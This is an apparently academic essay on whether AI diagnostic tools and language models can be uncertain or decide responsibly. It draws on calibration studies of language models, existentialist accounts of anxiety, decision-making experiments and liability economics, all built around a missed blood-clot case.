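The *Brier score* takes account of this. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. For the man who died, the tool's 3% scores 0.94, and the doctor's original 10% would have scored 0.81. For a patient without a clot, the same estimates would score 0.0009 and 0.01. Over many patients, a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the probability she believes.

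All of these measures assess how good the numbers are. A printed table that sorted patients by age and symptoms could score well on all of them.

### Uncertain information and an uncertain system

In *Can machines be uncertain?*, Luis Rosa (2026) distinguishes uncertainty in the information a system has from the system's own attitude of leaving a question open, which he calls *subjective* uncertainty. People can have either without the other. Someone may be completely sure that intelligent aliens live on a distant planet although her evidence leaves this open. Someone else may doubt that he can learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he can.

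The same mismatch can occur in a machine. In one of Rosa's examples, people label product reviews as sincere or sarcastic, and they disagree about reviews that contain the phrase "Thanks a lot". A neural network trained on these labels may still classify such a review as sincere, with no uncertainty in its output.

Rosa uses "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty in the information, but engineers who report a network's epistemic uncertainty mean ignorance in the model. Rosa notes that this is roughly what he calls *subjective* uncertainty.

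Rosa holds that a system can be uncertain without being conscious or having a full-blown mind, as long as its internal state plays the right causal role. Suppose a diagnostic program stores a 90% probability that a patient has a disease. If someone asks whether the patient is free of the disease, the stored figure should lead the program to answer 10%. If it answered 100% instead, it would be strange to call it uncertain, whatever number it had stored. Such a program can also be uncertain implicitly. If it assigns 90% to one claim and 80% to an independent claim, it can already assign 72% to both being true, even if nobody has asked.

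Rosa describes two ways neural networks can realise uncertainty. An output of 0.6 is a *point-wise* realisation, because that single output expresses the uncertainty. In a *distributed* realisation, no single output expresses it. He imagines a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals but has not learned enough about bears, so it classifies some bears as mammals and leaves others unclassified. Its uncertainty about whether all bears are mammals lies in the strengths of its connections taken together. This is possible only if the network can give an output that means neither "mammal" nor "non-mammal", since otherwise it must classify every animal as one or the other.

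Rosa thinks that distributed uncertainty has the right causal role because it makes the network leave particular bears unclassified. A point-wise output has no such effects until a larger system uses it. The bear example seems less convincing than he suggests. A dictionary that omits some words for animals is not uncertain about what they mean, and the network's failure to classify some bears could be the same kind of gap. Rosa adds that the network must be designed to take a stance on the question. This rules out some silly cases but not the dictionary, since its editors also meant it to define the words it lacks.

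### Questions without candidate answers

Rosa argues that someone can be uncertain about a question without giving probabilities to its possible answers. In his example, Maria, a young student, has learned that there are eight planets in the solar system but not which ones they are. Her teacher asks what the largest planet is. Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer. She has never heard of Jupiter, so she has no probability for "Jupiter is the largest planet", and her uncertainty is directed at the question itself.

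Perhaps Maria's uncertainty is a belief that she doesn't know the answer. Rosa replies that small children and animals can be uncertain without having any beliefs about their own minds. He thinks a program could be uncertain in this way too. It might store a question, search its knowledge for an answer, find none and keep the question as part of its picture of the world, without handling any probabilities.

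This matters in medicine because the right diagnosis may be one nobody has thought of yet. The tool's 3% applies to a single candidate diagnosis. A doctor who asks herself "What is making this man breathless?" may not have a complete list of candidates. She could add "something else, 5%" to her list, but that would not express what she is trying to find out.

Rosa's account also helps with the earlier example of software that blocks a discharge until somebody enters a travel history. The software stores a question that affects what happens next, but so does a shopping website that won't accept an order without a postcode, and few people would call the website uncertain about where the customer lives. It requires a postcode no matter what else it has stored. A medical system would look much more like it was trying to settle something if it asked about travel only when the answer could change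 its estimate, and not when a scan had already ruled out a clot.

### When only part of a system is unsure

Part of a system may seem uncertain even though the whole system behaves as if it were sure. In Rosa's example, a network gives a claim a probability of 85%, but a larger program treats any claim above 80% as true and draws further conclusions from it.

We could say that the whole system is uncertain but ignores its own uncertainty, which is a natural way to criticise it. But then we seem to need a rule for when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts. If a program contains one network that is sure and another that is not, and always follows the sure one, it would be odd to call the program uncertain. Rosa therefore prefers to say that the 85% is not a state of uncertainty, because it does not make the larger system hesitate. He admits that we can then no longer accuse the system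 of ignoring its own doubts. We can still say that its information should have left it in doubt.

Rosa must say what counts as acting as if one were certain, which is difficult. A woman who boards a plane acts in most ways as if it will land safely, but she may still listen to the safety briefing and leave a copy of her will with her sister. An agent that sends home everyone with less than a 5% chance of a clot need not treat the matter as settled either. Suppose the man phones the next morning about a pain in his calf. If the agent had stored only "no clot", the call would not lead it to reconsider anything. If it had kept the 3% and now raised its estimate and called him back, it would be reasonable to say that it had left the question unsettled overnight. We cannot tell from the discharge alone which kind of agent it was.

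### Uncertainty that no percentage captures

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that much of the uncertainty in professional work cannot be put into numbers. They imagine a physician whose patient keeps coming back with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. An AI system might give the physician a probability for each disease, but the physician also has to decide how to interpret the symptoms, what to write in the record, and whether to ask about abuse directly when disclosing it could be risky.

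Delacroix and her co-authors use the term *hermeneutic* uncertainty for cases where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in more than one way. It differs from a lack of data, which more information could in principle fix. Part of it is *ethical* uncertainty, which they think arises because human values are unfinished. Knight distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty, and they add cases where the question is whether thinking in probabilities suits the decision at all.

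More elaborate mathematics would not remove the problem. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati list several alternatives to a single probability, such as intervals and probabilities of probabilities. An interval might help the physician estimate how likely the patient's partner is to read the record, but it would not help her understand what it would mean to respect a patient who did not want to talk.

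This is a good argument against treating the tool's 3% as a complete account of the doctor's doubt, but a weaker one against machine uncertainty. Rosa also thinks that some uncertainty is not numerical, and his program could store "Should she ask?" as an open question. The program might still not grasp why each answer could be a mistake. Delacroix and colleagues do not claim that machines can never grasp this. They propose that professionals should work out together how AI systems express such uncertainty, for example by suggesting that the physician give the patient more time to tell her story. A simple program could print that suggestion whenever someone had visited four times in a month, and the physician might then keep an important question open even though the program itself had no open question.

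A more sweeping objection is that "uncertain" describes a human experience and applies to machines only figuratively, as "angry" applies to the sea. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when scientists attribute degrees of confidence to language models, they are making literal claims, which may be true or false. They think it is plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and say the usual experiments may not detect such states reliably.

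That scientists mean something literally does not make it true, of course. But the objection has a further problem, which is that people are uncertain about many things without experiencing anything at the time. While the doctor is stitching a wound, she is still uncertain whether her sister will visit at the weekend, although the visit is nowhere in her thoughts. We say this because of what she would do if the question came up, such as ring her sister before buying food. A machine could at least in principle have a state with effects like these. (Whether a responsible decision also requires felt uncertainty is a separate question.)

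### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by looking at the probability it gives to the words of its answer, or by asking it how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model's reply to that question is only more text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do.

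Some models nevertheless do quite well at assigning probabilities to their answers. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing would have done.

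Because there was only one volunteer, this is weak evidence of how models compare with people in general. A model can also get a better Brier score by answering more questions correctly, not only by giving lower confidence when it is wrong. Still, the models generally stated about 25% confidence on the impossible questions, which suggests that they can often distinguish a guess from an answer they have some basis for. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that such figures may partly reflect the wording of the request.

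Models' estimates of their own chance of success can be much less accurate on harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The estimates implied that the model would solve about 54 of them, but it solved 9. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas an estimate of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25.

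The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems on which it had given itself at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. This evidence is thin, because there were few successes and some relied on related arguments. The design may also exaggerate the model's overconfidence. A model that chooses problems because it rates its chances highly will tend to choose ones where it has overestimated those chances, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value.

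None of this settles whether the model was uncertain. Mathematicians also spend years on problems they wrongly expected to solve, and their poor calibration does not mean they had no doubts. Calibration shows how far we should rely on an estimate, but we need other evidence to tell whether the estimate reflects an attitude.

### Does stated confidence report an inner state?

A speaker's stated confidence can match either her accuracy or her actual confidence without matching the other. A quack who is 95% sure of his cures and says so reports his confidence faithfully, even though most of his patients stay ill. A clerk who reads out the hospital's statistics may be perfectly calibrated without having any opinion about the patients. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term *faithful calibration* for a match between the confidence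 a model expresses in words and its internal confidence. Faithful calibration is more relevant than accuracy to whether a model has attitudes.

Several studies have found useful information inside models that their stated confidence leaves out. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models often state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right, while the spread of their word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that when a forecasting model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that makes estimates from a model's internal activity.

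In Rosa's terms, a successful probe shows that the model contains information about whether its answers are right, but it remains to be shown that the model uses that information. Researchers fit such a probe using a record of which answers were right, so its success does not establish that the model knew more than it expressed. A laboratory can likewise extract information about a disease from a blood sample without the blood having a view about the diagnosis.

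Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, provide better evidence, because they changed a model's internal activity and measured the effect on its stated confidence. They mainly used an open model called Gemma 3 27B. They copied the internal activity at the line break after a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence answer. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swapping the activity between two high-confidence answers did not have this effect. Other tests suggested that the model evaluates its answer at this point, stores the result and retrieves it when it states its confidence. The stored evaluation also contained information that was not in the word probabilities.

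This counts against the idea that a statement of confidence only imitates how people talk, because the statement depends on an earlier state of the model that concerns the particular answer. But that state may have little to do with whether the answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared two patterns of internal activity in three smaller models, one that went with being right and one that went with stating high confidence. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions, the patterns scored below 0.04. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, a related measure fell as low as −0.63. If the tool works like these models, asking it for a diagnosis and a confidence level together could make the confidence level less reliable.

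Training is a further reason for caution. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, describes a "credibility trap", in which any training that shapes a system's reports about its inner states makes those reports suspect. The phrase "I'm not certain" might then be no better evidence of an inner state than an apology the firm had trained the tool to print. Petruzella also finds it suspicious that people take a model's reports of uncertainty seriously while dismissing its claims to have experiences. But there is a good reason to treat them differently, because researchers can compare a report of uncertainty with what the model gets right and what it does next, and nobody has an equivalent check for a report of experience.

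### Does confidence change what a model does?

On Rosa's account, the most important evidence is whether a model's confidence affects its conduct. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first measured the model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, then asked the same questions again and allowed it not to answer.

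GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor of which ones it declined as the question's difficulty or subject matter. The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline, though it was a poorer guide to whether they were right. We would expect this if the statements expressed an attitude. For example, a man who wrongly doubts that he can learn Italian may not sign up for lessons.

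In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it. This may not prove that confidence controls the decision, because they chose which activity to change by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with cases in which that preference was weak. Strengthening that preference would make the model decline less often whether or not the preference had anything to do with doubt.

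They also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a certain threshold, and otherwise to ask for the advice of an "oracle", a model that knew all the answers. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o decline more often, but it applied the threshold badly. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it should have answered, but it was as likely to decline. The models only had to print a "5" to ask for advice, and no oracle ever replied, so the experiment does not show that they would have used the advice.

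These models are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may behave differently, but they may not be better at leaving questions open. In the *ConfidenceBench* tests, GPT-5 generally had better Brier scores when it reasoned more before answering. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer.

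A hospital could look for stronger evidence that its own tool is uncertain. It could prepare pairs of charts that both lack a travel history, where a long flight would change the estimate for only one patient, and see whether the tool asks about travel only for that patient. It could then supply the answer and see whether the tool revises its estimate and stops asking. The next day, it could report a new symptom without mentioning clots and see whether the tool returns to the question. A fixed rule might pass any one of these tests. If the tool passed all of them in situations nobody had prepared it for, it would be hard to explain its behaviour without saying that it had treated the question as unresolved. On the evening the man came in, the tool gave its 3% estimate without asking about travel, and nothing it did afterwards suggests that it treated the question as unresolved.

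## Whether a responsible decision requires anxiety

If the tool had passed all of those tests, asking the man about his flight and coming back to the question the next day, it would have counted as uncertain on Rosa's functional account. Existentialist philosophers think a responsible decision also requires anxiety, by which they mean the experience of facing the fact that nothing has settled the matter for the person deciding.

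### What existentialists mean by anxiety

Philosophy Now's *Kierkegaard Young Free and Anxious* explains that, for the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, fear concerns threats from outside, while anxiety concerns what a person might freely choose to do. A walker on a cliff path may fear that the edge will crumble, but he is anxious, in Kierkegaard's sense, when he notices that only his own choice keeps him from jumping.

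In a passage from *The Concept of Anxiety* (1844), reprinted by The Marginalian (2013), Kierkegaard compares anxiety to the dizziness a man feels when he looks into an abyss. The dizziness comes from his eye as much as from the drop, since he would not have felt it if he had not looked down. Kierkegaard calls anxiety "the dizziness of freedom" and says it arises when someone looks down into the possibilities their freedom gives them and grabs hold of something finite for support. The doctor in the clot case may have felt something like this while she had only her own 10% estimate and could as easily order the scan as send the man home. The tool's 3% estimate then gave her a number to hold on to.

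Martin Heidegger (1927), in *Being and Time*, also thinks anxiety has no particular object. In anxiety, the familiar world stops feeling like home, and a person who has mostly done what "they" do sees that her life is hers to choose. Death has a special role in this because, as Heidegger writes in the chapter *Dasein's Possibility of Being-a-Whole*, "no one can take the Other's dying away from him". A colleague can stand in for the doctor at a meeting, and could give his life to save hers, but she would still have to die her own death later. Heidegger thinks facing this frees a person to choose among the possibilities she has in the meantime.

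Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, connects anxiety with responsibility. During the war, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who lived only for him. The student could not tell from the Christian doctrine of loving one's neighbour whether to help his mother or his fellow fighters. Sartre thinks that even a sign from heaven would not have helped, because the student would have had to interpret it. Similarly, someone who hears a voice must decide whether it is an angel's. People are therefore "left alone, without excuse". An officer who sends men to their deaths feels anguish even when he is under orders, because he has to interpret them. Sartre would presumably say that "the system advised it" does not excuse the doctor, because she decided that the tool's paragraph of reasons was good advice.

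Simone de Beauvoir (1947), in *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, reports the complaint that existentialism gives people no principle for making choices. The complaint is a serious problem for Sartre's more extreme statements. If staying with his mother could not be better or worse than leaving, it is hard to see why the student agonised over the choice. His anguish makes more sense if he had good reasons for both options and they did not settle the question. The argument about machines needs only this weaker claim.

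### Deciding, choosing and applying a rule

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a similar argument about computers. According to Just Tech's summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he held that *deciding* is a computation that people can in principle program, while *choosing* is the product of judgment and can take account of things like emotions. He thought we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack compassion and wisdom.

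The French philosopher Jacques Derrida used "decision" for roughly what Weizenbaum called choice. In *Force of Law* (1990), he argues that someone who only applies a rule has made no decision. A judge who reads off a verdict already fixed by law is working as a calculating machine, and we may call the verdict legal but should not call the judge responsible. In his view, ignoring the law would be no more just, so a judge must know the rule and still decide afresh whether and how it applies to the case. He thinks the decision therefore always goes beyond what the judge knows, and he cites Kierkegaard's remark that the moment of decision is a kind of madness.

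Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Heidegger, connected responsibility with emotional risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Existentialism* credits his 1972 critique of AI with starting a line of work that uses existentialist ideas against the picture of the mind as a store of representations. In *On the Internet* (2001), he argues that people become experts only if they get emotionally involved. A beginner follows rules and can blame them for failures. A more advanced learner has to choose a plan when the rules don't cover a situation, and feels responsible for the result. Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner's research on nurses, which found that those who would not accept remorse over mistakes and joy in good work stopped improving. He also took from Kierkegaard the idea that a commitment gives life meaning only if the person risks being hurt by its failure.

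Dreyfus's claim has held up poorly as an account of skill in general. Programs have learned to play Go far better than any human by playing millions of games against themselves, without regretting their losses. Dreyfus may still be right about how people learn and about what a commitment is.

### The argument about machines

These writers do not all make the same argument, but together they suggest the following one:

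1. Someone decides responsibly only if she settles a question that rules and reasons leave open, and takes the choice as her own.
2. She can do this only if she is aware that nothing else has settled the question for her.
3. This awareness is anxiety, and only a being whose own existence is at issue for it can have it.
4. The existence of today's machines is not at issue for them.
5. Today's machines therefore do not decide responsibly.

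The first premise is too strong. If a patient's chart records a penicillin allergy, a nurse who withholds penicillin has no open question to settle, but she is still responsible for what she does and would be to blame if she gave him the drug. Sartre could reply that she chose to follow the chart. But if following a rule always involves a choice, a clerk who reads figures off a table is choosing too, and Derrida can no longer contrast deciding with applying a rule. It seems better to limit the premise to hard cases, such as the clot case, where the doctor could not tell from the 10% and 3% figures how much risk was acceptable for this man.

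Heidegger's reason for the fourth premise is that the tool's continued existence is a question for the hospital but, as far as anyone can tell, not for the tool. This is a better defense than pointing out that a machine only calculates, as some people would. That defense has the same problem as Keshet's argument, because a low-level description of a brain leaves no room for an open question either.

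The second and third premises are the distinctive ones, and people defend them in two ways that are easy to confuse. One defense is that anxiety makes decisions *better*, which experiments can test. The other is that anxiety makes a decision the person's *own*, which would matter even if the anxious person chose no better than anyone else.

### Does anxiety make decisions better?

The best-known evidence that feelings improve decisions comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994. A player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, choosing each time from four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry penalties, which total $1,250 for every ten cards from A or B and $250 for every ten from C or D. The player therefore loses $250 overall on ten cards from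 A or B and gains $250 on ten from C or D.

In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead. They measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players had worked out. After some losses, the healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and they began to avoid the bad decks before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, while three healthy players chose well without ever fully working it out.

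Damasio's explanation is that the body marks an option as dangerous before the person can reason about it. On this view the doctor's unease as she opened the discharge form could have been worth more than the tool's paragraph. Later experiments weakened the case for this:

- Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) asked players more detailed questions about the decks. Players who chose well could usually already say which decks were better, so there was no need to suppose that the body knew first.
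- Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and penalties. Players now sweated more before choosing the *good* decks, and chose them all the same. The response may therefore reflect how much money is at stake, and not whether the choice is a bad one.
- Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks look attractive at first because the heavy penalties come later. When they moved some penalties to the start, patients with similar brain damage did about as well as healthy people. These patients may mainly have trouble giving up a good first impression.

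People sometimes make better decisions without anxiety. In an experiment by Shiv and colleagues (2005), players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so it made sense to bet in all 20 rounds. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion bet in about 84% of rounds, and healthy players in about 58%. The healthy players became more cautious after a loss, although a loss didn't change the odds of the next toss.

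Both games have a correct strategy that a short program could find. A program that tried each deck repeatedly and kept a running average of the results would move to the good decks without any anxiety. The skin measurements, if they detect an emotion at all, detect something closer to fear of a particular deck than to the awareness of having to choose with no basis for the choice. We can therefore learn very little from the experiments about whether anguish would have helped Sartre's student choose better. They do suggest that a hospital should judge a doctor's unease by its results, as it would any other warning signal. Her unease is useful if it makes her ask about a flight, but not if it makes her scan everyone with a cough.

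### Does anxiety make a decision one's own?

None of this would trouble most existentialists, who never claimed that anxious people win more money. According to Guignon and Aho's *Existentialism* (2004), they claim that experiences such as anxiety allow someone to take over a life that was not really hers before. A doctor who has always discharged the patients her colleagues would discharge may have an excellent record without ever having decided anything herself.

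Calm experts are a counterexample to the claim that a responsible decision requires anxiety. Suppose a consultant who has seen thousands of breathless patients looks at a breathless man, thinks for a moment and sends him home without any unease. When he dies, she says that the decision was hers and explains why she made it. It would be strange to call her less responsible than a nervous junior doctor who had made the same decision.

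Heidegger has a reasonable answer to this. *Being and Time* describes real anxiety as rare, so he cannot have thought that it accompanies every responsible decision. He also writes of a "sober anxiety" that goes together with "an unshakable joy", which does not sound much like worrying over a form. The consultant may have faced her freedom years ago, perhaps after her first serious mistake, and made her decisions in light of it ever since. This also fits Dreyfus's account, in which experts act calmly because of what they went through while learning. But this answer changes the requirement from a feeling at the time of the decision to something in the person's past, much as Roy's defenders had to do for the dying judge.

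Sartre gives a worse answer, which is that people who show no anxiety are disguising it or running away from it. That is surely true of some people. But if it is true of everyone who seems calm, no observation could count against the theory, and someone could equally claim that the tool's even tone hides its anguish. Sartre would reply that he knows people are free and so have something to run from, whereas the tool does not. But then freedom is the difference between the doctor and the tool, and looking for signs of anxiety adds nothing.

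A harder case is a doctor who, because of her temperament or a medical condition, has never felt anxious about anything. She knows that the evidence was inconclusive and that she could have ordered the scan. After her patient dies, she visits his widow, answers every question, accepts the penalty and changes the way she works. Most people would be glad to have her as their doctor. It is hard to say what else she would have to do to be fully responsible.

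An existentialist could say that she does have anxiety, because anxiety is the awareness of having had to choose without grounds that settled the choice, with or without a racing heart. That seems the best reply, but it concedes a lot by making the requirement a kind of self-knowledge and a willingness to answer for the choice. A critic of machines can then no longer rely on the fact that they do not feel dread.

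One could argue that a responsible decision requires the feeling of anxiety itself. According to an essay in The New York Times, we come to understand "feelingly" that we are free when we are anxious, and Kierkegaard's anxiety is probably no different from the kind people take pills for. This view has some merit, since a man can know for decades that he will die and only grasp it when he sees his X-ray. But we judge that he has grasped it partly from what he does next, such as ringing his brother after years of silence. If a doctor who feels no dread already acts as people do when they have grasped such a thing, it is unclear what dread would add to her responsibility.

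Anxiety is also not enough for someone to own a decision, because it often drives people to hand the decision to someone else. A junior doctor who cannot bear the choice may accept whatever the tool prints because it ends the discomfort. Heidegger distinguished two ways of caring for another person. One can "leap in" and take over the other's burden, or "leap ahead" and help him face it. He was writing about people, but a tool that prints "3%" is closer to leaping in, and one that displays "Has he travelled recently?" and leaves the doctor to find out is closer to leaping ahead. The second tool would leave her more anxious, but she would probably also make more of the decision herself.

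### A language model's anxiety score

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) measured what they call anxiety in OpenAI's GPT-4, using a standard psychological questionnaire that asks people how tense, worried or calm they feel at the moment. Scores run from 20 to 80. Given the questionnaire alone, the model averaged about 31, which counts as low anxiety in a person. After it processed accounts of traumatic events, such as a military ambush, it averaged about 68, which counts as high. When the researchers added relaxation exercises after the traumatic account, the average fell to about 44.

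This shows that distressing text changes how the model answers later questions about itself. That matters to companies that offer chatbots for mental health support, because their users often write about traumatic events. But the story was still in the model's input when it filled in the form, and an actor who had just read the same story could produce a score of 68 without being upset. Ben-Zion and colleagues do not claim that the model felt anything. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may score differently.

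It would be more significant if the same stories changed what a model decided. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of this in GPT-3.5, an even older model. Text meant to induce anxiety changed how it explored its options in a simple decision task and made its answers more prejudiced. However, this shows an influence on the model's choices, while the existentialists were asking about an awareness of having to choose. If the doctor had scanned every patient one afternoon because she had read a war memoir over lunch, the book would have affected her decisions without making them any more her own.

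In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland (2026) suggests that we can look for bad feelings in machines without first settling whether machines are conscious, by asking whether a system has states that *would* be good or bad to be in if it were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. We know they don't, whatever we think about shark consciousness, because they lack the cells needed to tell colours apart. By this standard a questionnaire score is poor evidence, because it is based on the words the model printed, and those words may not match any state that functions in the model as something to escape.

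### Machines with needs

A better candidate would be a machine for which things can go wrong. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose building one in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Living things have to keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within certain limits (*homeostasis*), and Man and Damasio think feelings tell an animal how well it is doing. Engineers usually make robots tough, but Man and Damasio would make them vulnerable, with soft bodies full of sensors that register damage, and have them learn to keep themselves intact. A robot like this might acquire something like feelings, and with them its own reasons to prefer one action to another.

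They proposed such a robot but did not report building one. The proposal also falls short of anxiety in Heidegger's sense. A thermostat keeps a room within limits, and a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when the battery is low, but neither has to wonder what sort of life to lead. To be anxious, a robot would have to treat its own survival as something it could risk or give up for the sake of something else.

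Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, get somewhat closer, because their machine has to be uncertain about its own needs. It is a program that tries to stay "alive" in a simple virtual world by meeting three needs. It receives only limited signals from its simulated body, so it has to infer which need is most pressing and how confident to be in each plan for meeting it, and revise both as it goes. Solms and colleagues contrast it with language models, whose mistakes don't affect their survival. They think such a system's changing confidence about whether it will survive is the physical basis of feeling.

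Solms and colleagues describe a possible test of whether their agent has feelings. Zebrafish will return to a place where they have received a drug with no nutritional value, which many scientists take as a sign that the fish like how it feels. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise keep returning to a place where it receives signals that used to mean a need was being met but no longer do. The paper gives no experimental results, and they do not think passing would prove much, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor would pass too. They care more about how the agent works. It runs the same way every time someone starts the program, but because it knows its body and its world only through its own model, its future is open from its own point of view. They suggest that this could give it an experience of free choice.

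That suggestion is helpful even if the agent feels nothing. If physics also determines what people do, human anxiety cannot be the perception of a gap in the chain of causes. It might instead come from having to decide without being able to look up the answer in advance, and a machine could be in that position too.

The agent still differs from Sartre's student because it compares its plans on a single scale, called expected free energy, and takes the one that scores best. The student had no such scale, and if someone had offered him one, he would have had to decide whether to trust it. The two cases are otherwise similar. Solms and colleagues insist that the agent's needs are different in kind, so being very hot cannot make up for being short of oxygen, just as no amount of help for France would have been help for the student's mother.

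The other difference, explained in a technical note to the paper, is that the agent does not adjust its behaviour by representing its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of its beliefs and changes with new observations. If anxiety is the awareness that one must choose without a ground, this agent has at most the uncertainty without the awareness. Solms and colleagues are still developing the system, and a later version might also represent its own uncertainty.

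A robot with feelings about its own condition would have doubts about itself, not about other people. A robot porter with a fragile body might hesitate at the top of a staircase, which would also protect the patient it was carrying, but worrying about its body would give it no reason to ask a breathless man whether he had just come off a long flight. Man and Damasio saw this difficulty and suggested that a well-behaved robot would also need empathy.

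## Whether an AI system can be made to bear a loss

A law could make an AI system pay for harm even if the system has no feelings. Companies already pay damages, although a company feels nothing beyond what its members feel. But when a company pays, its owners become poorer. If an AI system paid, somebody else might become poorer while the system lost nothing.

### How partners split a loss

Economists have a theory of how partners should share a risk. Karl Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, worked it out for insurance companies that take over parts of one another's policies. Robert Wilson (1968), in *The Theory of Syndicates*, extended it to any group that makes a risky decision together and divides the result. Both look for *efficient* splits, which cannot be changed to make one partner better off without making another worse off.

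How much of a shared risk each partner should take depends on her *risk tolerance*, an amount of money. Someone with a tolerance of $30,000 would be roughly indifferent to an even chance of winning $30,000 or losing $15,000. A common simplification, exponential utility, assumes that a person with wealth *x* and tolerance *τ* values her wealth at −exp(−*x*/*τ*). Her tolerance is then the same however rich she is, and an extra dollar is worth exp(−*x*/*τ*)/*τ* to her.

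Suppose two partners agree on how likely a loss is. In an efficient split, the ratio between what an extra dollar is worth to one and what it is worth to the other must be the same whether or not the loss occurs. Otherwise both could gain from a trade in which one gives up some money if the loss occurs and gets some if it does not. With exponential utility, the ratio stays the same only if

*x*₁/*τ*₁ − *x*₂/*τ*₂

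stays the same. A loss must therefore reduce the partners' wealth in proportion to their tolerances. Partners with tolerances of $30,000 and $10,000 split it three to one, so if they lose $8,000, one pays $6,000 and the other $2,000.

Both can gain from this. Suppose the chance of losing the $8,000 is one half. If each partner faced the whole risk alone, the more cautious one would pay up to about $4,780 to be rid of it, and the bolder one up to about $4,270. If they share the risk three to one, it is as bad for the two of them together as a certain loss of about $4,200. If they disagree about the probability, the one who thinks the loss less likely should take more of it, and the other should pay her to do so.

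Suppose the hospital in the clot case owes the man's widow damages, and its contract says that the tool will pay a quarter. The tool has no money, so a person or a company bears its share. The firm that owns the tool may pay it, an insurer may pay it, or the widow may go without.

The rule assigns most of a loss to whoever has the highest risk tolerance. A partner with a high tolerance still prefers having $2,000 to not having it, but isn't much troubled by uncertainty about whether she will. If the tool has no preference between having money and not having it, it has no risk tolerance, high or low. The rule then doesn't apply to it, and its indifference to losing is not a reason to give it a large share.

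### An agent with a small bond

If an AI agent had to keep a bond of, say, $50,000, a court could take damages from it, but this may do little to prevent harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a party has too little reason to take care if it is *judgment-proof*, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

Suppose the agent's work has a 2% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and a $4,000 precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution is worth buying for society because it reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $10,000. But the agent can lose only its $50,000 bond, so the precaution reduces its expected payment only from $1,000 to $500. An agent that wanted to keep as much money as possible would buy the precaution only if its bond were above $400,000. With a $50,000 bond, the victim would bear the other $950,000 if the harm occurred.

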